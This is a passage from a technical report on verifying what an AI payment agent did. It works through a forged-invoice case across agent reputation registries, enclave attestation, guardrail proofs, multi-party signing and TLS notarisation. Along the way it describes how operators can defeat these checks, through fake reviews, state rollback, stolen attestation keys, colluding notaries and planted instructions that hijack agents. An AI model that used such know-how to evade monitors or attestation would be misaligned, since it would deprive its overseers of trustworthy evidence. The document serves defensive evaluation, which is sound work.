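ERC-8004 is the best-known attempt to give agents a shared system of this kind. It specifies three public registries, for agents' identities, clients' feedback and validators' findings. Ethereum's *ERC 8004* lists several ways to establish trust, including client feedback, re-execution by validators who put down deposits, zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware. The identity and feedback registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026.

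*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of about 173,000 agents and 155,000 pieces of feedback on three blockchains, up to 13 May 2026. An agent's owner and authorised operators can't rate it, but any other account can, without a deposit or any previous dealings with the agent. The owner can therefore review it from a second account.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
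|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing theirs | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Feedback with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The researchers looked for fake reviewers by tracing where each account got its first money and flagging those with a common source. Unrelated people can get their first funds from the same place, so a shared source isn't proof. But the largest groups also moved from agent to agent with the same scores and labels, which looks much more like an automated campaign than independent reviews.

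Manipulation is cheap because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average and accepts almost any number as a score. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one new rating of

*v* = (*n* + 1) × *τ* − *n* × *m*

moves the average to any target *τ*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. Restricting scores to the range from 0 to 100 would help only a little, because most agents have so few ratings. The median agent would need just one extra rating of 100 to reach an average of 90.

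The standard warns against using unfiltered averages and leaves outside services to select trustworthy reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that these services had not yet solved the problem, but they didn't establish that false scores had caused anyone a financial loss. The median agent in their payment data on Base had received only $0.70, though that is 259 times the cost of manipulating its score.

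More recent figures show rapid growth but a similar concentration. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey since updated with data to 1 September 2026, reports 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains. Only 21,872 addresses wrote the 505,567 pieces of feedback, and a single address wrote all the feedback on the Gnosis blockchain.

### The missing validation registry

The validation registry would be more relevant to payment 7, since it is meant for checks of an agent's work rather than customers' opinions. According to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Validation Registry* (2026), anyone can request a check of an agent and choose the validator, who then publishes a score from 0 to 100. An operator can therefore pick a friendly validator, so the firm would have to choose the validator itself or rely only on scores from validators it already trusts.

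Xiong and colleagues found no live validation registry on the three main networks they studied. In late April, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed the registry only on test networks, where the money has no value, while a working group finished the procedure for trusted hardware.

There is no sign that the standard's shared validation registry has launched since. 0G Labs (2026) announced in July that its blockchain had joined the standard, but with only the identity and reputation registries. Shen and colleagues also measured activity only in those two. Nillion (2026), a company that runs its own network on top of Ethereum, says it launched a validation layer for ERC-8004 agents in February. This is the company's own service, separate from the shared registry.

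### Payment 7 before a validator network

The table assumes that enough validators are honest to meet the network's threshold and that the network puts a digest of each claim on a blockchain.

| Failure | Validators re-run the model | Validators judge the payment or vote on a fact |
|---|---|---|
| Later alteration | Detectable once the digest is on the blockchain | Detectable once the digest is on the blockchain |
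| Missing record | Undetected, because validators see only what someone submits | Undetected unless the firm or somebody else raises the payment |
| False capture | Detectable if the false entry is the model's output, but not if it is the prompt or a tool's result | Detectable if validators have reliable evidence from the bank |
| Split view | Detectable if readers compare their copies with the digest | Detectable if readers compare their copies with the digest |
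| Substitution | Very likely detected for an open-weight model, if the validators do the work | Undetected |
| Faithful record of a wrong act | Undetected | Detectable if enough validators recognise the mistake |

If a forged invoice caused the promised model to make payment 7, a re-run would probably produce the same request to pay account 9042, so the operator would pass the check. To find the mistake, the validators would have to compare the account with the firm's supplier list, which the firm could do itself for almost nothing.

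## Trusted hardware and remote attestation

A simple program could have stopped payment 7 by comparing the account with the firm's supplier list before the money left. But the program would run on the operator's machine, where the operator could alter it or switch it off. Trusted hardware partly solves this problem. The processor runs the program in an enclave, which even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change, and signs a statement identifying the program it loaded.

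### What an enclave isolates, and from whom

On an ordinary computer, the operating system can read and change the memory of every program. A hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer, can do the same to each virtual machine. The operator controls both, so it could change an account number that the agent is handling. An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks all other software from accessing it.

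Intel's SGX isolates part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine. None of them covers graphics processors (GPUs), on which language models usually run, so NVIDIA has added similar protection to some of its GPUs. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves rely on Amazon's hypervisor to isolate each enclave, so their users have to trust Amazon.

The operator still controls everything around the enclave. It can switch the enclave off, choose which invoices to send it, block its messages and delete any data the enclave stores on disk.

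### Remote attestation step by step

The firm can't inspect the operator's processor, so it needs evidence that it can check from a distance. Suppose the operator has agreed to run a program that passes the agent's requests to the bank, applies the firm's rules and records every call. Attestation of this program works as follows, with invented and shortened digests:

1. The processor computes a digest of the program as it loads it into the enclave. This digest, here 52ae, is the measurement.
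2. The firm sends a random number that it has never used before, here 9f31. Cryptographers call this a nonce.
3. The program hands the processor this number, together with a digest of any data it wants to tie to the statement, such as an invoice and the resulting payment request.
4. The processor signs the measurement, the number and the digest with a private key that the operator is not supposed to be able to read. The manufacturer has certified the matching public key.
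5. The firm checks the certificate and the signature, confirms that the number is 9f31, and compares 52ae with the measurement it expected.

In symbols, the signed statement is

*σ* = Sign(*m* ‖ *n* ‖ *d*), where *d* = H(*x* ‖ *r*).

Here *m* is the measurement, *n* the firm's number, *x* the program's input and *r* its output.

Without the random number, the operator could run the approved program once, save the signed statement and present it again while running something else. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tried this attack and two others on a small test system. The system rejected the old statement because its number was wrong. It also detected a change in the model's measurement and a false result attached to a genuine statement. Sokolov used a software imitation of a security chip, so the test shows that the procedure works but did not test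 the strength of real hardware.

An auditor who examines payment 7 a year later is too late to send the program a random number for that payment. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a way around this for a system that scores research proposals. The program creates its own signing key inside the enclave, and the attestation certifies that key. The program then signs each result, together with a timestamp from an outside authority. The invoice program could sign a record of each of its 12 payments in the same way.

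### Who has to be honest

The firm no longer has to take the operator's word for which program ran, but it has to trust several other parties:

- The chip maker. It certifies the keys, so it could make an ordinary computer pass for an enclave. A mistake in the chip's design can have the same effect. With Nitro Enclaves, Amazon takes this role.
- The author of the program. A hidden back door or an ordinary bug could let the operator redirect a payment. Publishing the source code helps only if somebody competent reads it.
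- Whoever publishes the expected measurement. The digest 52ae means nothing until someone says which program it belongs to. If the operator keeps the list of approved measurements, it can add a program that pays strangers.
- Whoever checks the statement. Many clients would leave this to a specialised service, which should be independent of the operator.
- Anyone who can physically reach the machine, for reasons that the attacks below make clear.

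Bicakci sees a conflict of interest if a funding agency keeps its own list of approved measurements, and would prefer that an independent body keep it. The firm could also build the program from its source code and compute the measurement itself, as long as the same code always produces an identical file. A public log of permitted programs would at least prevent secret additions.

### The right program can still do the wrong thing

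A valid attestation shows which program the processor loaded, but not whether the program behaved correctly or its inputs were true. Bicakci makes this distinction for research grants, where attestation can establish that the approved model scored the unaltered proposal, but the score may still be biased or wrong. The measurement also describes the program only at the moment of loading, so it doesn't change if an attacker later exploits a bug and takes control.

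Many agents depend on a commercial model that runs on its developer's servers. If the invoice program calls such a model over the internet, the attested code determines which service it contacts. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the code can also check the service's certificate, so that nobody can impersonate the service. But the provider could switch to a cheaper model without changing the invoice program's measurement. The firm would have to trust the provider, or choose one that runs the model in its own attested enclave.

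The operator carries the messages between the enclave and the bank, but the same certificate check prevents it from changing them unnoticed. If the program is sound, its record of the bank's reply is therefore much better evidence than a line in the operator's own log.

Forged invoices are harder to deal with because the enclave protects them in the same way as real ones. The model may therefore output a request to pay account 9042 while every check passes. The operator could be the forger, and would need no special equipment to give the enclave a false document.

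Bicakci proposes cleaning documents before the model reads them. The software removes invisible text and unusual characters, flags phrases that look like instructions, and records digests of the original and the cleaned version. This should catch some hidden instructions, but not an invoice that openly gives new bank details. The cleaning takes place outside the enclave, so an auditor would have to repeat it on the original file to be sure that nobody had tampered with the cleaned version.

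A fixed rule protects the firm better. If the program in the enclave refuses to pay any account that isn't on the supplier list, it will block payment 7 however convincing the invoice is. The list must be part of what the processor measures, or the firm must sign it. Otherwise, the operator can add account 9042 to the list.

### Restoring an older state

An enclave loses the contents of its memory when it stops. A program that needs to remember which invoices it has paid must therefore save its state on a disk, which the operator controls. Encryption prevents the operator from reading or editing the saved state, but the operator can still keep an old copy and restore it later.

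Suppose the program saves its state after every payment. The operator stops the enclave after payment 7, restores the state from after payment 6 and restarts the enclave. The old state decrypts correctly, the measurement is still 52ae, and the firm's random number is new, but the restored state has no record of payment 7. The program could pay the same invoice twice or give the firm a log that ends at payment 6.

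The usual defence is a counter that can only go up and that the operator can't reset. Each time the program saves its state, it increases the counter and stores the new value with the data. After payment 7 the counter is at 7, so the program will reject a saved state numbered 6. The firm has to trust whatever keeps the counter. Outside witnesses who hold the latest digest of the program's log could serve the same purpose, if the program consults them whenever it starts.

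### Proving that a guardrail ran

A guardrail is a program that checks what an agent receives, says or does, and blocks whatever breaks its rules. A developer may claim to use one but leave it out to save money. Proof-of-Guardrail, a system published in March 2026 by Jin and colleagues, most of them at the company Sahara AI, uses an enclave to prove only that an agent runs with a particular guardrail. The enclave first loads and measures an open-source guardrail and a wrapper that all the agent's inputs and outputs pass through. It loads the developer's private agent only afterwards, so the agent can stay secret.

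The team tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They changed a line of the guardrail's code, a random byte of the attestation and the agent's response, and the check failed every time, as it should. The enclave made the guardrail and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower. Creating an attestation took another tenth of a second, and checking one took about five milliseconds.

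The machine cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much, mainly because a Nitro enclave has to keep all its software in memory and so needs a larger machine. The difference is small in absolute terms, since the larger machine costs about $140 a month and the smaller one $8.

Jin and colleagues warn against treating a valid proof as proof of safety, and they give several reasons:

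- Guardrails make mistakes. In their tests, Llama Guard 3, a model that detects unsafe content, found only 54% of the unsafe examples.
- The guardrail's code is public, so a dishonest developer can practise against a copy until something gets past it.
- A flaw in the wrapper could let the private agent run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail. They suggest restricting the developer's part to text prompts, which can't run commands themselves.

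Their own test shows the problem with outside models. The guardrail called Llama Guard 3 through an outside service instead of running it in the enclave, and the agent called its main model, GPT-5.1, the same way. The attestation therefore proved that the guardrail's code requested a verdict from the service, but the user had to trust the service to run Llama Guard 3.

### Omega: attesting the input, the policy and the result

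*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that brings the model inside the protected area. Omega runs many agents in one AMD virtual machine and connects it to an NVIDIA H100 GPU, which has its own attestation. After each task, Omega produces a report that covers the agent's code, the model, the user's input, the user's policy and the result. It also keeps a tamper-evident log and uses a counter to detect whether an older state has been restored.

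The policy is especially relevant to payment 7. Omega checks every tool call against it outside the agent's reach and blocks the calls that it doesn't allow. In slightly simplified notation, the firm could write:

allow payment if function = "pay" ∧ amount ≤ 5,000 ∧ account ∈ suppliers.

Because the firm submits this policy itself and the report includes a digest of it, the operator can't secretly add an account to the list. But the report would be equally valid for a badly written policy. If the firm wrote 50,000 by mistake, Omega would enforce and attest that limit.

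In tests on web tasks, Omega took 7% longer on average than agents in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than agents in containers. The paper claims that Omega matches the performance of deployments without this protection, which is fair only for the comparison with virtual machines. Attesting the platform, the model and the agent took about 25 seconds in total, though Omega can reuse most of that work. Attesting the input and output of each task added about 0.2 seconds, which would hardly matter for 12 payments a day.

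Bodea and colleagues also used a program for checking security protocols to prove that a valid report means the result came from a genuine Omega system. The proof assumes that the chips' own attestations are sound, and the design explicitly leaves physical attacks out of scope. The prototype lacked the inner barrier that separates the agents from Omega's own components, so the researchers estimated the barrier's overhead instead of measuring it.

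### AEGIS: attesting behaviour without an enclave

Unlike Omega and Proof-of-Guardrail, which start from the program, the AEGIS system in *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the agent's observed actions. AEGIS protects shared research supercomputers from agents that an attacker has hijacked through planted instructions. Before a job starts, it creates a profile of the files, network addresses and tools the job needs. A collector in each computer's operating system then records what the agent does and sends a signed report to a central verifier every second. If the agent does something outside this profile, AEGIS can slow it down, suspend it or end the job.

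AEGIS detected all four types of attack tested, in three trials each, about half a second after the attacks began. It raised no false alarms on 42 harmless actions, and the verifier used very little computing power. These results are encouraging, but the tests were few and the developers designed them.

AEGIS uses the word "attestation" but doesn't use an enclave. It relies on the operating system, collector and job scheduler working correctly, and the operator would control all three in the invoice case. It could help an honest operator catch a hijacked agent, but it doesn't protect the firm from a dishonest operator.

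AEGIS may also be too slow to protect payments. The attacks typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes before AEGIS detected them. Losing that much of a large research dataset is trivial, but a request to pay $4,800 into account 9042 can fit in 519 bytes, and the bank may carry it out immediately.

### TRACE: a common format from a vendor

Each of these systems has its own kind of record, and TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an attempt at a shared format for attested records of agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), a TRACE record links the hardware environment, software, policies, types of data and tools that an agent used. TRACE builds on existing internet standards for attestation and on SCITT for placing records in a public log.

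The Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, announced in August 2026 that it would govern the specification. OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing software, developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and a research institute. All three companies sell products or services based on enclaves. Vendor involvement is normal for a technical standard, and neutral governance may reduce OPAQUE's influence, but these companies have an interest in persuading customers that agents need attested hardware.

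The software library for TRACE had nearly 135,000 downloads within ten weeks of its introduction in June. Automated systems often download the same package many times, so the download count is a poor measure of how many organisations use it.

A TRACE record for payment 7 could show that a particular program applied a particular policy and called the bank's payment tool. Confirming that the money arrived would still depend on the bank's reply, and the record wouldn't show whether the invoice was genuine. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, says TRACE can prove what agents actually did, but that claim is too broad.

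### Physical attacks on the chips

All these guarantees except AEGIS's depend on the hardware. Since September 2025, researchers have broken the main server enclaves in four attacks that require physical access. The cost given below for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, the university behind the attack. The costs for the other three come from news reports: SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, The Hacker News (2025) on TEE.fail, and SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

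| Attack | Published | Access | Equipment | Affected protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Limited physical access to the server | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory |
| WireTap | October 2025 | Physical access to the server | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and, indirectly, NVIDIA's GPUs, with newer DDR5 memory |
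| DDRop | September 2026 | Brief physical access and control of the server's software | Under $200 | Intel TDX and SGX and, to a lesser extent, AMD SEV-SNP |

Some of the attacks expose private data, which harms the firm but doesn't alter payment 7. Attacks that extract attestation keys are more serious. The WireTap team told The Hacker News that anyone with such a key can pass off an unprotected machine as genuine SGX hardware. TEE.fail extracted keys even from some fully updated machines that still counted as trusted, and used them to run AI workloads outside NVIDIA's protection. An operator with stolen keys could likewise run a cheaper model or a fraudulent payment program while presenting a valid attestation.

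DDRop defeats a different guarantee by making the processor accept out-of-date memory as current. The attack is similar to restoring an older state, as described above, but it affects a running enclave. On Intel TDX, the researchers used it to take full control of a protected virtual machine and forge attestations.

### The manufacturers' replies and the fixes

Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will resist these physical attacks. Responding to Battering RAM and WireTap, Intel said that its memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. It did not plan to register the attacks as vulnerabilities. SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue mitigations for TEE.fail, and both gave a similar answer about DDRop.

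Intel recommends an additional integrity feature against attacks like Battering RAM, available on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. But Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists both processor families among those affected by the TEE.fail attack, so a newer chip solves only part of the problem. A complete fix will probably require new hardware, because *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to the way current processors encrypt memory, which manufacturers can't change with a software update.

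Other recent attacks require control of the host server but no physical access. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes one that lets a malicious host run its own code inside a protected virtual machine. AMD rated it medium severity and released updates for most affected processors in 2025. Fabricked, an attack covered by Tom's Hardware, forged attestation reports with a 100% success rate. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another attack that can forge them.

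The firm can require a processor with up-to-date protective software, since the attestation includes the version. This check may still fail on AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that an attacker can extract the secret that such a chip uses to derive its signing keys. The attacker could then claim to run the latest version while running an old, vulnerable one.

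### Why ownership of the machine matters

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a company that rents a server from a large cloud provider. The provider guards its buildings and would lose a lot of business if its own staff attacked customers. The firm's situation is different because the party it wants to check on may own the machine. An operator that owns the server has its passwords, unlimited time and no guards to get past. Researchers at KU Leuven say their attack can leave no trace, so inspecting the server might reveal nothing.

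The equipment for any of these attacks costs less than payment 7. The attacks still require considerable skill, although the DDRop researchers have published their design and code. Carrying one out would be a lot of work for a single $4,800 payment, especially when forging an invoice costs nothing. But an operator could extract an attestation key once and use it to deceive every client, so the effort might be worthwhile for a company that handles millions of dollars.

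The firm could require the enclave to run in the data centre of a cloud provider independent of the operator. The operator would then have no physical access to the hardware and no control of the hypervisor, but the firm would have to trust the cloud provider with both.

It would also have to confirm that the enclave was really there, which ordinary attestation doesn't show. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that attackers could divert an attested connection to a compromised machine. None of the seven ways the researchers tested of tying the attestation to the connection prevented this.

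Intel suggests that machine owners identify which hardware certificates they hold, so that clients know who is responsible for physical security. *TEE Anchor* similarly proposes that an organisation vouch for the machine. Either measure would make it harder for the operator to substitute a server in its own office, but the firm would have to trust an organisation as well as the chip.

### Payment 7 in an enclave

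The table assumes the enclave runs a sound program that applies the firm's rules and signs a record of every call. The last column shows what remains if the operator has extracted an attestation key.

| Failure | Enclave intact | Operator holds an attestation key |
|---|---|---|
| Later alteration | Detectable, because the operator can't sign a changed record | Undetected unless an outsider holds the original |
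| Missing record | The program can't skip a record, but the operator can withhold one or restore an older state if there is no counter | Undetected |
| False capture | Prevented for the program's requests and the bank's replies, but not for invoices that the operator supplies | Undetected |
| Split view | The operator can show a reader an older or incomplete log, but can't change the account number in it | Undetected unless readers compare copies |
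| Substitution | Detectable for everything that the processor measures, but not for a model behind an outside service | Undetected |
| Faithful record of a wrong act | Prevented if the payment breaks a rule in the program, and otherwise undetected | The operator can remove the rule |

The enclave could also help establish whether an employee made payment 7 by hand. The firm would give its bank credentials only to a program that had passed attestation, and the program would keep them inside the enclave. If the bank statement then showed a payment with no matching record from the enclave, the firm would know that the credentials had leaked, the operator was withholding a record, or the enclave had failed.

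## Multi-party computation

In multi-party computation, several parties compute a result together from secret inputs, and none of them sees the others' inputs. The firm has to trust that certain parties won't collude, rather than trust a chip as it does with enclaves.

Developers use these techniques for three different jobs: splitting the key that authorises a payment, proving what a website sent back, and running the language model itself. A product that does one of these usually doesn't do the others, though products of all three kinds may be labelled "MPC".

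### Splitting a secret into shares

Suppose the firm wants two servers to work with the amount of payment 7, $4,800, without either learning it. It picks a random number between 0 and 9,999, here 7,313, and gives it to server A. Server B gets 7,487. The two shares add up to 14,800, and the last four digits are the amount. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, write this as

*x* = *x₀* + *x₁* mod 2ⁿ,

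with 2ⁿ in place of 10,000. Each share alone is a random number that fits every possible amount equally well.

The servers can also calculate with shares. For payment 6, which was $1,200, they hold 2,950 and 8,250. To add this payment to the other one, each server adds its own two shares and keeps the last four digits. Server A gets 263 and server B gets 5,737, which add up to the correct total of $6,000. Multiplying two secret numbers, or testing whether an amount is under $5,000, is harder because the servers have to exchange messages.

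This method needs every share. Shamir's secret sharing, from 1979, can work with any two out of three by hiding the secret in a straight line. Take the secret 17 and a random slope of 40, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 101:

*f*(*x*) = 17 + 40*x* mod 101.

The three shares are *f*(1) = 57, *f*(2) = 97 and *f*(3) = 36. Any two points determine the line and therefore *f*(0). The first two shares give *f*(0) = 2 × 57 − 97 = 17. A single point is consistent with all 101 possible secrets. Real keys use much larger numbers.

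### How many parties may collude

All these protocols assume that fewer than a stated number of parties collude. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) states that in a scheme that needs *t* of *n* parties, fewer than *t* compromised parties can neither authorise an operation nor learn the secret. If *t* parties collude, they can do both.

Ma and colleagues' system has two servers, and its guarantee fails if they collude. *Synopsis* (2025), a system that gives journalists counts in answer to their questions about private messages, stays secure as long as one server is honest, whatever the others do.

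If two of three parties secretly pool their shares, they can produce a signature that looks exactly like a proper one, so collusion may leave no trace. The firm therefore needs to know who owns each party, as it does with a log's witnesses.

### Threshold signing: who approved payment 7

Suppose the bank accepts payments from the firm's account only if they are signed with a certain key. The operator, the firm and an outside company each hold one share of that key, and any two of them can sign together.

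Systems can use the shares in two ways, according to the documentation of MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet. Some rebuild the key once enough shares are present, while others use threshold signatures, which combine partial signatures and never rebuild the key. In the first kind of system, whoever rebuilds the key could keep a copy and sign alone from then on.

A Schnorr signature, a common type, shows how partial signatures work. Its main part is

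*s* = *k* + *e* × *x*,

where *x* is the private key, *k* is a random number for this signature only, and *e* is a digest computed from the payment request and some public values. With the shares above, the operator turns its 57 into *x₁* = 2 × 57 = 13, and the firm turns its 97 into *x₂* = −97 = 4, again keeping remainders after division by 101. The two numbers add up to the key, 17. Suppose *e* is 2 and the two parties choose the random numbers 20 and 30:

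- the operator computes 20 + 2 × 13 = 46;
- the firm computes 30 + 2 × 4 = 38;
- the sum is 84, which is also what the full key would give, since 50 + 2 × 17 = 84.

The bank checks the result the same way it checks any other signature. Real protocols add steps that stop a dishonest party from choosing its random number to its own advantage.

*Guardian* describes a wallet of this kind for AI agents. The agent, a human and a "governor" program each hold one share. The governor checks each request against the rules and helps sign only those that pass. Signing took a median of 1.1 seconds with all the parties on one machine, and a real network would add some delay. A governor with the firm's supplier list would have refused payment 7. But an operator that ran both the agent and the governor would hold two shares, which is enough to pay anyone.

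Cobo (2026), which sells cryptocurrency wallets, launched a commercial version in May that splits the key between the user and Cobo. Both systems sign blockchain transactions, so the firm could use one for payment 7 only if its bank agreed to accept such signatures.

### What a threshold signature proves

A valid signature on payment 7 shows that at least two of the three parties approved a transfer of $4,800 to account 9042, provided nobody stole or pooled their shares. It doesn't show which two. PolicyLayer's *What is an MPC Wallet?* notes that the signature looks the same as one from an ordinary key. The firm knows whether it used its own share, and if it didn't, the operator and the outside company must have signed. But the firm can't prove this to a court from the signature alone, so each party should also sign a record of its approval with its own key.

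If the firm wants a veto, it could split the key between itself and the operator and require both shares. Then nobody can pay without the firm, but losing either share stops all payments.

Software flaws can also reduce the number of parties an attacker must control. In August 2023, the wallet company Fireblocks disclosed flaws in several widely used threshold-signing protocols. The flaws let an attacker who controlled one party obtain the whole key, even in wallets designed to withstand one dishonest party.

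### The Bybit theft

A signature doesn't show that the approvers understood what they signed. On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the largest such theft on record. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, Bybit's staff thought they were making a routine transfer from an offline wallet to one connected to the internet.

The wallet required at least three people to approve the transfer. The approvers were senior Bybit staff, according to S&P Global's *Bybit Hack Underlines Importance of Cyber Resilience* (2025). Rivas, Santos and Sanz explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (2025) that the attackers changed what the approvers saw on their screens, tricking them into authorising a different transaction.

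The false display came from Safe, the outside company that provided the wallet software. In a forensic report quoted by DL News, the security firm Sygnia traced the attack to malicious code in Safe's infrastructure and said it had found no break-in at Bybit.

Bybit used a multi-signature wallet rather than multi-party computation. Each approver had a complete key, and a program on the blockchain counted the signatures. The extra approvers gave little protection because they relied on the same software. Threshold signing has the same weakness, because honest share-holders will also sign the wrong payment if their screens show false information. A committee whose members all use the same AI judge has a similar problem.

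In the invoice case, the operator's screen could show account 5518 while the request contains 9042. The firm should therefore use its own software, on its own machine, to read the account number from the exact request it is about to sign and check that number against its supplier list. This would stop payment 7 even if the operator's screen showed 5518.

### Proving what a website replied

Threshold signing does not show how the bank responded. On its own, the operator's record of the response is no more convincing than a screenshot, even though the agent and the bank communicate over TLS, the encryption behind "https" web addresses. Both sides of a TLS session share the keys that protect the data. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) explains that the agent's side can therefore write any reply it likes and give it a valid authentication code.

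Zhang, Maram and Malvai (2019), in *DECO*, solve this by bringing in a helper during the session. Their method needs no trusted hardware and no change to the website. TLSNotary is an open-source project that works on the same principle. It calls the agent's side the prover and an outside helper the notary. For payment 7, the steps are roughly as follows:

1. The prover connects to the bank, and the notary joins in. They split the session keys so that neither has a complete one.
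2. They jointly compute the encrypted payment request, and the prover sends it. To the bank, this looks like an ordinary connection.
3. The bank replies. The prover commits to the encrypted reply, for example by fixing its digest, before it could have forged a different one.
4. The notary signs a statement about the session without having seen its contents.
5. The prover shows the firm the parts with the amount and the account number and keeps passwords hidden. The firm checks these parts against the notary's statement.

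The great advantage over receipts that the bank signs is that the bank doesn't have to do anything.

### When the notary colludes

If the prover and notary collude, they have both halves of every key and can fabricate the whole session. Every check will pass, and the firm will believe that the bank confirmed a payment to account 5518.

The firm can rule this out by acting as the helper itself, but it must then be online for every payment. An auditor who wasn't there would still have to trust that the firm and the operator didn't collude. TLSNotary's documentation says the protocol has no trust assumptions, while *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) says that a verifier must absolutely trust the notary. These statements don't conflict, because the documentation is referring to someone who takes part in the session and the review to someone who relies on a notary's signature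 afterwards.

TLSNotary suggests requiring attestations from several independent notaries. Each would presumably need its own session, so the agent would have to repeat the action for each notary. That is fine for downloading a bank statement but not for sending a payment. Splitting one notary's role among several parties would avoid the repetition, but TLSNotary says this isn't practical yet.

The connection can also drop after the bank has paid but before the notary has signed. The payment will then have no proof, and starting again could pay the invoice twice.

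### Speed and adoption

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) applied TLSNotary to AI agents that call commercial models over the internet. This produces evidence of which service the operator contacted, which model it requested and what the model replied. If the reply contained an instruction to pay account 5518 but the bank received one to pay account 9042, either the operator's software changed the number or somebody bypassed the agent.

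In tests with five models, the first call took 16% to 77% longer than an unprotected one. By the 32nd call of a conversation, the delay had grown to two to eight times the normal duration, because each call sends the whole conversation again. Four of the five models exceeded three times by that point, although the paper describes the overhead as typically below that. With GPT-4o, a call took 7.3 seconds instead of 2.2. The delay would hardly matter for an agent that pays 12 invoices a day, and summarising older parts of the conversation would reduce it.

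The public notary in these tests accepted only 4 kilobytes of outgoing data per session, which a long invoice could exceed, while the researchers' own notary accepted 64 kilobytes. The researchers also acknowledge that an operator can choose which proofs to reveal or reuse an old one, and that anyone who stole the notary's key could forge proofs.

TLSNotary offers a faster version in which the helper only forwards the encrypted traffic and the prover supplies a zero-knowledge proof afterwards. An attacker can defeat this version by diverting the helper's connection to a fake server, according to TLSNotary's documentation page *Proxy Mode*. This version, too, relies on the prover and an outside helper not colluding.

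The software has reached its first beta release. Speed may be a bigger obstacle to adoption than trust. TLSNotary reports that Peer, a prominent user of such proofs for payments, moved its checks to an Amazon enclave, which cut the time from about 30 seconds to under one second. TLSNotary, which says it isn't neutral, objects that users' privacy now depends on the hardware.

### Running the model itself

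Multi-party computation can also run the language model. The firm splits the prompt and the invoice into shares and sends them to two or more servers, so no server sees the invoice. The servers compute on the shares, and the firm adds up their results to read the answer.

The difficulty is the number of messages. To multiply two shared numbers *x* and *y*, the servers use prepared shares of random numbers *a* and *b* and of their product. They reveal only *u* = *x* − *a* and *v* = *y* − *b*, which look random, and then compute shares of

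*xy* = *ab* + *ub* + *va* + *uv*.

Servers can do many multiplications in one exchange. But language models also contain steps such as comparisons and exponentials, which need several exchanges each and take up most of the time.

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems for private inference, including some that use other forms of encryption. The table gives three of its examples. A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training.

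| System | Who computes | Published time per token | Projected time per token for 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two parties, with random data prepared by a third | 23–38 seconds for 7–13 billion parameters, excluding preparation | About 115 seconds |
| PUMA | Three parties | 164 seconds for 7 billion parameters | About 27 minutes |
| BumbleBee | Two parties | 832 seconds for 7 billion parameters | About 2.3 hours |

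If the request for payment 7 were 50 tokens long, PUMA would need more than two hours to generate it, even with a model far smaller than the leading commercial ones. That estimate uses a time per token that leaves out the initial processing of the prompt. *From Models to Services* (2026) gives a longer time for PUMA, about five minutes per token. SIGMA looks much faster, but it needs 255 to 419 gigabytes of prepared data for each query.

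The table can't serve as a ranking because the systems make such different assumptions. Of 1,891 pairs, Das and colleagues found only one that was directly comparable. The projections are also uncertain because nobody has run a fully protected model of that size. Since 2024, the largest conventional model run with full protection has had 13 billion parameters.

Ma and colleagues report a speed-up of 1.24 to 1.50 times over SIGMA. But running a 70-billion-parameter model this way is projected to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much as ordinary use, so improvements of this size won't make the method practical for the invoice agent soon. If the model is secret, its owner would also have to take part, and few owners have much reason to at this cost.

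### A secret input doesn't guarantee a correct result

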